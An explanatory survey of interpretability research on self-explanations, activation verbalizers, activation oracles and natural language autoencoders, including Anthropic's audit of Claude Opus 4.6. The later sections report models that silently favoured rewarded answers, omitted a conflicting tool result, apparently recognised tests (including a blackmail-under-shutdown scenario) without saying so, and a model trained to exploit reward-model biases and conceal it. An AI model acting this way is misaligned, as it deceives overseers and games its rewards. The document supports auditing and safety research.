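Suppose an observer predicts the screening model's answers to 100 changed résumés. Without the explanation she gets 60 right, and with it 72. The explanation has removed 12 of her 40 errors, or 30%. As a formula, this is

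(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.30

Mayne and colleagues call this the normalized simulatability gain. Dividing by the observer's original error rate makes easy and hard tasks comparable. An observer who improves from 90% to 93% accuracy also scores 0.30, because the explanation removes three of her ten errors per 100 predictions. If an explanation lowers an observer's accuracy from 60% to 54%, the score is −0.15.

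The results depend heavily on which similar cases the researchers use. Random edits can produce patients who make no medical sense, and if a case is too different from the original, the observer has to guess what else the model knows. Mayne and colleagues therefore used 7,000 pairs of real records that differed in at most two details. The pairs came from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

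All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave explanations that helped observers on average. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would remove 78% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 36%.

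#### Explanations from other models

An explanation might improve predictions by stating a sensible rule for this kind of case, even if it does not describe the model's own reasons. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of errors removed, averaged over the three strongest models in each family.

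| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than those from other models in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of the difference may come from written reasoning that only the model itself can consult, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

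Models have a modest advantage in explaining themselves. Explanations from outside models provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of a model's own explanations, even though the outside models had only the question and the answer. So another capable model could have provided most of what an observer learns from a model's own explanation. An outside explainer might be good enough for predicting ordinary cases, but it would be at a disadvantage where a model behaves differently from other models, which is often where people most want an explanation.

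#### Where the explanations mislead

The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, including the commercial ones.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A person who had read only the first explanation would have thought that sex played no part in the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

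When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if education or occupation had changed, while changes to protected characteristics such as sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, removing only 6% of errors, compared with 43% on the diabetes data. An average over seven datasets is therefore a poor guide to how far the employer can trust explanations of hiring decisions.

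The test also measures only whether an explanation predicts well. A false explanation, such as the one based on race in Rudin's COMPAS example, can also predict well as long as the similar cases preserve the correlation it relies on.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Researchers who want to train a model to give its true reasons have to construct the correct answers by experiment. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this one word at a time. If a model judges "I hate waking up early" to be negative, they black out each word in turn and compute

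influence of a word = probability of "negative" with the word − probability without it

The most influential word, here "hate", becomes the correct explanation. The model then learns to explain its answers by naming that word, blacking it out, or replacing it so that the answer changes, as in "I love waking up early".

An explanation passes if changing the text accordingly changes the model's answer. On short texts labelled as positive or negative, training raised the pass rate of a model with 13 billion weights from 14% to 26% when it named the word, from 11% to 20% when it blacked the word out, and from 30% to 60% when it replaced the word. Blacking out even the most influential word changed this model's answer in only about 30% of the training examples, so the trained model was close to the limit for explanations that name a single word.

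Scores rose after training in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three explanation styles. Doi and colleagues also found that training in one style helped with the others, and they saw signs of improvement on tasks outside the training. When the 13-billion-weight model could name any number of words, its score rose from 23% before training to 44% after, though naming more words also gives a model more chances to change the answer.

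All of these explanations are still very short. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) worked with explanations in ordinary sentences. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one illustration, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that he wanted to be helpful. If the text says he "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if adding the word changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

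The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and those that score higher become more likely. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

They computed the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For example, if an insertion changes the answer in 50 cases and not in another 50, and the explanations mention it in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets no credit. For inserted words, training brought the correlation to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

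Cheah and colleagues also tried an easier kind of training, which only taught the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but learning to detect the influence did not reliably teach them to disclose it. When asked for an explanation, they still tended to write that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

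The gains carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of insertion. After training on single words, Llama had a correlation of only 0.18 on inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no such transfer. The size of the gains is also uncertain. The paper reports identical results for both kinds of training on inserted opinions, which may be a mistake. Before training began, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, so if training changed the models' decisions, some explanations may describe how the models used to behave.

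Karvonen and colleagues got wider transfer by training on more varied material, their thousands of edits to real conversations. Their models learned to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models also improved on conversations from a new source and on questions with planted hints, although the training was not designed for hints. For comparison, the researchers cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

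After this training, the models predicted the effects of edits to their own conversations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a strong outside model that had only read the conversations. Opus did no better when it could also use tools that described the target model's activations in words. The employer can test a known edit directly, so an explanation is more useful when it names a cause he had not thought of.

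The researchers therefore also trained the models to explain unexpected answers in their own words, with less success. After training, a Qwen model with 397 billion weights was 68% accurate at recognising when a hint had swayed it, up from 59%, compared with 64% for Opus. The eight-billion-weight model did not improve. On new conversations, explanations produced after training helped weak observers predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones because they often contained confident but false claims that a specific edit would change the answer.

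## Asking an explainer model about invented people

Most explainers in the last section saw only text, such as a question and its answer or a conversation. If the screening model rejected the applicant because of something that doesn't appear in the text, an explainer has a better chance of finding it in the activations. The employer could ask a verbalizer, an explainer model that reads activations and describes them in words.

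He already has the résumé, though. If the verbalizer answers that the applicant is a man with eight years' experience in logistics, the employer learns nothing new. He needs privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that he can get only from its internals and not from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers provide any, in the end by teaching models facts about people who do not exist. (This is Millicent Li's group. Belinda Li's group did the study of self-explaining models in the last section.)

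### From activations to words

The simplest kind of verbalizer needs no training. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes it as two runs of a language model. In the first, the target model reads a text, and the software copies the row of activations for one token at one layer. In the second, a model reads a prompt such as "The official currency of x", and the software replaces the activations for "x" with the copied row. The model then completes the sentence as if "x" stood for whatever the row encodes. If the row comes from a text about a New Zealand coin, the completion should mention the New Zealand dollar.

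The second model is usually a copy of the target, since a model from another family needs a converter. But even a copy has not been trained to read rows pasted into its prompt from elsewhere, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one to do this in *LatentQA*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a commercial language model wrote the instructions for the target and the questions and answers about them. An instruction might tell the target to talk like a pirate, and a question might ask about the assistant's tone. The verbalizer, which Pan and colleagues call a decoder, learns to answer from the activations alone, and it receives the rows for a whole stretch of text instead of a single row.

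### The same score without the activations

Earlier evaluations tested verbalizers on facts, such as the currency of a country, the company behind a product or the sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues repeated six of these tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, using copies of the same model as target and verbalizer. They added a control in which an ordinary copy of the model got the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

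| | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes came last even though the scoring favoured it. The researchers tried every layer of the second model and gave Patchscopes credit if any of the attempts contained the correct answer. Its average for Llama rose from 38% to 49% when they ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

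This control shows that the tests are not evidence of privileged information, because anyone with the text and a copy of the model can do as well. It does not show that the verbalizers ignored what the target had computed. The text-only model has the same weights as the target, so both would come up with the same currency for New Zealand. The verbalizer would give the same answer whether it read "dollar" from a target that had already retrieved it, or read only "New Zealand" and supplied the currency itself.

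### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The verbalizer receives no text, so the second explanation can be right only if the text is recoverable from the activations. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a model only to reproduce texts from their activations, a procedure called input inversion. They trained it on ordinary web passages unrelated to the six tests.

With the rows for all the tokens, the copy was nearly perfect and reproduced the fragment "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" word for word. With only the last token's row, which is what Patchscopes uses, the copy had the right structure but the wrong details, giving the date as "September 23, 2003".

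They then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the questions from the six tests. It was right 64% of the time when the texts were rebuilt from the full set of rows, the same as the decoder's average. Texts rebuilt from a single row were enough to match Patchscopes on about half of the tests.

So the experiment shows that a verbalizer could get its score by first recovering the text and then answering as any chatbot would, but not that verbalizers do this. On the two tests about athletes, the decoder did 8 percentage points better than the model with the rebuilt text, so it may have used something more than the text. It may also just have been better at keeping its answers short, since only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted and the decoder had been trained to be brief.

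If the input is a résumé and the output is a description of that résumé, it hardly matters to the employer how the verbalizer produced it. He would want a test whose answer isn't in the text.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target on these 36,000 texts. They then gave the target only the words "My name is" and a name. The verbalizer had to identify the person's country, favourite food and other attributes from the resulting activations.

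There were three versions of the invented facts. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled one he comes from France and likes skiing. The fictional version has people like Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball. Here are the results for the country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer:

| | Plausible | Shuffled | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
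| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LatentQA decoder | 72% | 3% | 0% |

Judged only on the plausible facts, the decoder's 72% would look like good evidence that it can read what the target has learned. The text-only model, which has no information about Mohammad Aziz, scored half that, and its answers often exceeded the 20-token limit.

The shuffled facts show that the 72% came from the decoder recovering the name and guessing the country from it. When the decoder read a target that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the country that fits the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time.

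Patchscopes did better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games. But the number of popular sports is limited, and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model as many attempts, it reached 19% on both without access to any activations.

The fictional version removes this last kind of luck, because an invented word like "zephyrball" can't be guessed. Both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the facts by asking it to complete sentences about the invented people. It was right between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, while an untrained Llama got nothing right.

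### Whether the facts were there to find

A verbalizer could still score zero because the activations lack the information. Processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not particularly require a model to recall his favourite drink, so the drink might not be represented in the activations at that point. In that case no verbalizer could find it.

To test this, the researchers used a linear probe, which is about the simplest way to read activations. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers made a larger set of 200 fictional people with ten possible answers per attribute, trained the probe on 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. It was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So the activations contained some of the information, but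 not much of it in a form that such a simple method could use.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the verbalizers, because the probe chooses from a list of ten answers, while a verbalizer whose training data never included the word "zephyrball" has to produce it from a row of numbers. The paper's revisions suggest that this matters. In the first version, from September 2025, verbalizers scored zero on the larger set even after training on biographies from the invented world. In the final version, verbalizers with that training do about as well as the probe.

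The improvement doesn't seem to come from reading the target. Li and colleagues found that when a verbalizer had learned invented facts that the target had not, it stated them anyway. In another of their experiments, an ordinary verbalizer named shuffled attributes correctly in 2% to 3% of cases, whether or not the target had learned them. Once both models had learned them, the figure for most early layers was about a third. A verbalizer apparently has to know a fact before it can report it, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two models the fact came from.

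A verbalizer from a different developer, with different training, could avoid this problem. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on the six original tests, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama decoder. One of its wrong answers was that paella came from Japan. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have trained it adequately, but for now the explainers that work best are those whose knowledge is hardest to separate from the target's.

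### Steering the target

The tests so far check only a verbalizer's answers. Pan and colleagues also used their decoder to control the target's activations, and report that it could steer the target towards behaviours absent from the decoder's training. Input inversion doesn't explain this result as easily, because the intervention is on the target itself. If changing the activations in line with the decoder's reading changes the target's behaviour to match, the decoder must have detected something the target uses.

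However, steering shows only that the decoder has learned, in general, which activation patterns go with which behaviours. It doesn't show that the decoder's answer about a particular set of activations is true, which is the claim that failed on the invented people. An employer who asks about one rejected applicant needs that answer to be true, and a decoder that is good at steering may still fill in the details from what it learned in training.

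### Activation oracles

The strongest evidence that verbalizers can do more than describe the input comes from a later type, the activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept LatentQA's basic idea but trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks. It had to answer Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts (such as whether a film review is positive), and predict the words just before or after the stretch of text that the activations come from.

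The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds the target's activations to the rows of these placeholders:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the placeholder's own row, *v* is the row from the target, and the bars stand for the length of a row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20. The software shrinks *v* to the length of *h*, which gives (0, 5), and adds it to *h* to get (3, 9). Activations from different layers can differ a lot in size, and rescaling brings them to the same scale.

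Karvonen and colleagues built their own set of 100 invented people and trained copies of several models on it. Although the oracles had previously read only the original models, they named the right attribute about 14% of the time for the three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5 they were right 35% of the time, though the additional kinds of training made no clear difference there.

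These results are above zero, but the test was also easier. The attributes, such as pizza and mancala, were real ones in shuffled order, so lucky guesses were possible, and training might simply have made the oracles better at guessing. Running the same oracle on a copy of the target that was not trained on the facts would show how much of the 14% is luck. However, even a perfect oracle might not have scored very high, because the targets answered open questions correctly over 80% of the time but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

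Two other tests are harder to explain by guessing or by recovering the text. The first used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained by other researchers to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle read the model's activations while a user demanded the word and the model refused, and it named the word correctly 21% of the time. The best earlier method that looks inside the model was right 4% of the time, and always answering with the same one of the secret words would be right 5% of the time. The oracle could not have found the word by reconstructing the text, because the word never appears there.

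In the other test, the oracle received the difference between two sets of activations, one from an original model and one from a version trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Both models were given the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, including the text, and leaves what the extra training changed. An AI agent using the oracle's descriptions could typically identify the topic of the training, but not that the advice was bad. It did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. An employer whose supplier had adapted an open model for screening could try the same test with access to both versions.

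Karvonen and colleagues concede that simpler methods may work just as well for many purposes. On one of three tests with secret-keeping models, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a text that begins "The secret is", which requires no activations. Asking a model directly also worked well for detecting made-up answers.

Input inversion also still makes oracles hard to evaluate, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), because an oracle that rebuilds the surrounding text and answers from that can do as well as one that really reads the activations. The standard training encourages this rebuilding, since one of its three tasks is to predict the neighbouring words. The paper criticises that task and LatentQA's questions, and predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task.

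### Changing the question

The employer also has to decide what to ask. Li and colleagues reworded their questions in four harmless ways, for example from "The official currency of x" to "The monetary unit of x". On average the decoder's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points and that of Patchscopes by 1.4, from a much lower starting point. The averages hide some large swings, and on questions about where a food comes from, one rewording cut performance by as much as 60%. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a similar problem with a method like Patchscopes. When its researchers asked for the topic of a scientific document, the model replied that the document was empty. When they had it continue a sentence about a scientific abstract instead, the output did contain information about the topic. (They also failed to reproduce LatentQA from its published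 code, which Li and colleagues had managed to do.)

Leading questions distort the decoder's answers more. In one example, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When asked for the official currency, the decoder named the coin itself, but it correctly gave the New Zealand dollar as the monetary unit. When Li and colleagues added to the question that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was indeed the shekel. A more tentative suggestion, the Hungarian forint, had no such effect.

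An employer who suspects bias might ask an activation oracle, "Did the applicant's sex count against him?" The question suggests an answer, and oracles tend to give one even when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues report that they often guess wrong. Natural language autoencoders at least avoid leading questions, because they describe activations without being asked anything specific. With an oracle, the employer would do better to ask in several ways and include some questions to which the answer is known to be no.

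## Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used a new kind of verbalizer to find out why the model sometimes behaved strangely in tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the method. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is a few sentences of English. One model, the verbalizer, puts a row of activations into words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the words alone.

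LatentQA decoders and activation oracles learn from examples with known answers, which researchers have to collect. An NLA doesn't need such examples, because a computer can measure how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. It can therefore learn from the activations for any text.

### Turning numbers into words and back

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. The software takes a row of activations *h* from one layer of the target, usually about two thirds of the way through, and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The prompt asks for a description in four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, but it has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads the description and produces a row *ĥ*. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the two rows:

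loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The researchers convert this into the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average row over many texts:

FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average row would score 0.

Suppose there are only two texts, with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average of the rows is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each row is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.92, 0.39) for the first text and (0.39, 0.92) for the second, the squared error is about 0.16 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.68. The formula compares only numbers, so an FVE of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

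Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not learned to read activations in its prompt. To teach it, the researchers cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. One text on Korean history broke off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", and the summary included the need to finish the name. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this first stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses about the target, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* later tested how much the finished descriptions depend on them.

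The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same row, the reconstructor turns each into numbers, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. The reward is

reward = −log |*h* − *ĥ*|

Halving the distance therefore adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2. The researchers doubt the logarithm is necessary. In informal tests, descriptions were better written without it at the same FVE. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to get closer to the original rows. The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models tested and rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training steps.

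This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could score just as well by developing a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbalizer for moving away from the word probabilities it had after the first stage. To check for a hidden code, they shuffled the passages of finished descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

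The descriptions also became more informative during training, according to five tests in which the researchers knew something that the activations should contain. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one test. The researchers expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests, so, like the early tests of other verbalizers, they don't show that an NLA provides privileged information.

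### Chalnev's version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, which he describes in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. He used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. His verbalizer was first trained on LatentQA's questions and on predicting nearby words, rather than on Claude's summaries, and its descriptions were at most 128 tokens long.

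The descriptions were specific enough to find the right row among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev does not consider them good descriptions. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. He concludes that the training rewards guesses about the surrounding text, because any words that put the reconstructor into a similar state will do. He also worries that a verbalizer may supply answers itself, such as the result of a calculation that the target is only halfway through.

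### An English prompt answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic although the prompt was entirely in English. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a conversation in which the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", the apparent trigger. When the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

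They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. Each time, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

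According to the descriptions, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would teach a model to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in that. They searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

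This is better evidence than a test in which the answer is in the text, since a person reading the English prompt would have had little reason to think of Russian. However, Anthropic usually builds its verbalizers from early versions of Claude models, and if this one was trained on the same faulty examples, the NLA's answer might have come from its own training rather than from the target. This doesn't matter for finding the fault, because the examples were there either way. Retraining the target without them would be the most direct way to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

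### The tool that returned 492

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

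The model might have misread the tool's output, noticed the error and silently corrected it, or never used the output at all. The NLA's descriptions supported the last explanation. They indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to this stored answer when it wrote its reply.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which does not depend on the verbalizer. The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, and that a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the stored 491 influenced it more.

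The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, not before it. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user. The attribution graph supports the account of the stored answer but does not test this claim about deception. A graph that shows the model answering 491 rather than 492 would look much the same whether or not the model was, in some sense, hiding the conflict.

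### Editing the descriptions

Researchers can also use a description to experiment on the target. If the NLA's text indicates that the model is about to write one thing, they can edit the text, convert both versions back into activations, and test whether the difference between the activations changes what the model does.

The first experiment used a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it has "rabbit" in mind before it begins the second line. The NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They then computed

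Δ = *ĥ* for the edited text − *ĥ* for the original text

*h*′ = *h* + α · |*h*| · Δ / |Δ|

and put *h*′ in place of *h* while the model was writing. The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If the row has a length of 10 and α is 0.5, they move it by 5 in the direction of the edit.

At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers count only about half the attempts as successes, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the row with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

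Even when the intervention succeeds, it may do so only because the edited text contains the word "mouse", which makes the model more likely to write that word whatever it was planning.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number such as 42 and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, and the researchers changed them to say that even numbers were penalised. They applied the resulting Δ only at the token that closes the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, a larger effect than a random change of the same kind produced.

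The edit did not contain any odd numbers, so it cannot have worked by promoting particular words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures the model's underlying belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The activations clearly affect the choice, but the experiment would come out the same if they represented the task's instructions or a leaning towards one type of answer. This objection seems right, though it concerns what to call the state more than whether the NLA found something real.

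A more practical problem is that the behaviour is fragile. The share of even answers depends on the size of the reward in the formula and on other small details of the prompt. The effect also seems to disappear when someone sends the same prompt to Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's public interface, so outside researchers will have trouble repeating the experiment.

### Suspicions that the model did not mention

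Safety tests are only informative if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against it, and its written reasoning contained no hint that the situation might be staged. But one of the NLA's descriptions was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

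If the model recognised the test, its good behaviour is less reassuring. To measure how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activations at each one, and used a language model to grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as a case of recognition if at least one description indicated that the model had recognised the test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

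By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% on a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

Because one flagged description in 50 is enough to count a transcript, this measure could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The researchers therefore applied the same measure to real use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On ordinary conversations with Claude, from users who had agreed to this use of their data, the rate was below 1%. So false alarms probably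 don't explain a figure of 26%, but they could explain one only slightly above 5%.

The measure also misses a good deal. On the blackmail test it gave a lower figure than counting the transcripts in which Claude wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test. The percentages are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

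#### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

There is no record of what the model suspected, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion. First, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

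They also computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matching prompt that did not say so. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the NLA measure on each of six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure on each.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA tracks some difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that the difference has to be a belief. The model might instead represent that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of an exam, and that representation would also change if the wording were more realistic. This objection fits the rewritten prompts well, but it fits the second experiment less well because those two prompts differed in whether they mentioned testing, not in format. However, that experiment mainly shows that the NLA's explanations mention testing when researchers have put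 that idea in the prompt. In an ordinary run, the verbalizer might still turn "this looks like an exam question" into "the model knows this is an evaluation".

The researchers give two reasons for preferring the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. When asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed at the time, and it might not answer honestly.

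### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help to find a deliberately hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. In later stages of training, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

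An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover the odd habits and establish that the model had learned that they exploited errors in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two researchers had adjusted its instructions until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

How much the NLA helped depended on what else the agent could use:

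- Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even if they had a sparse autoencoder.
- With all of the training data, agents with an NLA won more often than those without. Sparse autoencoders again made no reliable difference.
- With only the data from the first stage, agents did well just by searching it, and the NLA did not help. Many of them searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford documents almost at once.

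Agents with only part of the data did better than agents with all of it. The researchers' explanation is that the agents expected bad behaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it.

In a typical successful run without access to training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it and applied the NLA to the response. Some of the resulting descriptions included the chocolate as an example of a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected it with the other habits. NLAs mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed with the motive behind it, and did not help much with finding more habits.

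A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. If an auditor ran the agent ten times, with a 13% chance of success each time, they would have a 75% chance of getting at least one correct report. But the other reports would probably name different causes, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which to believe.

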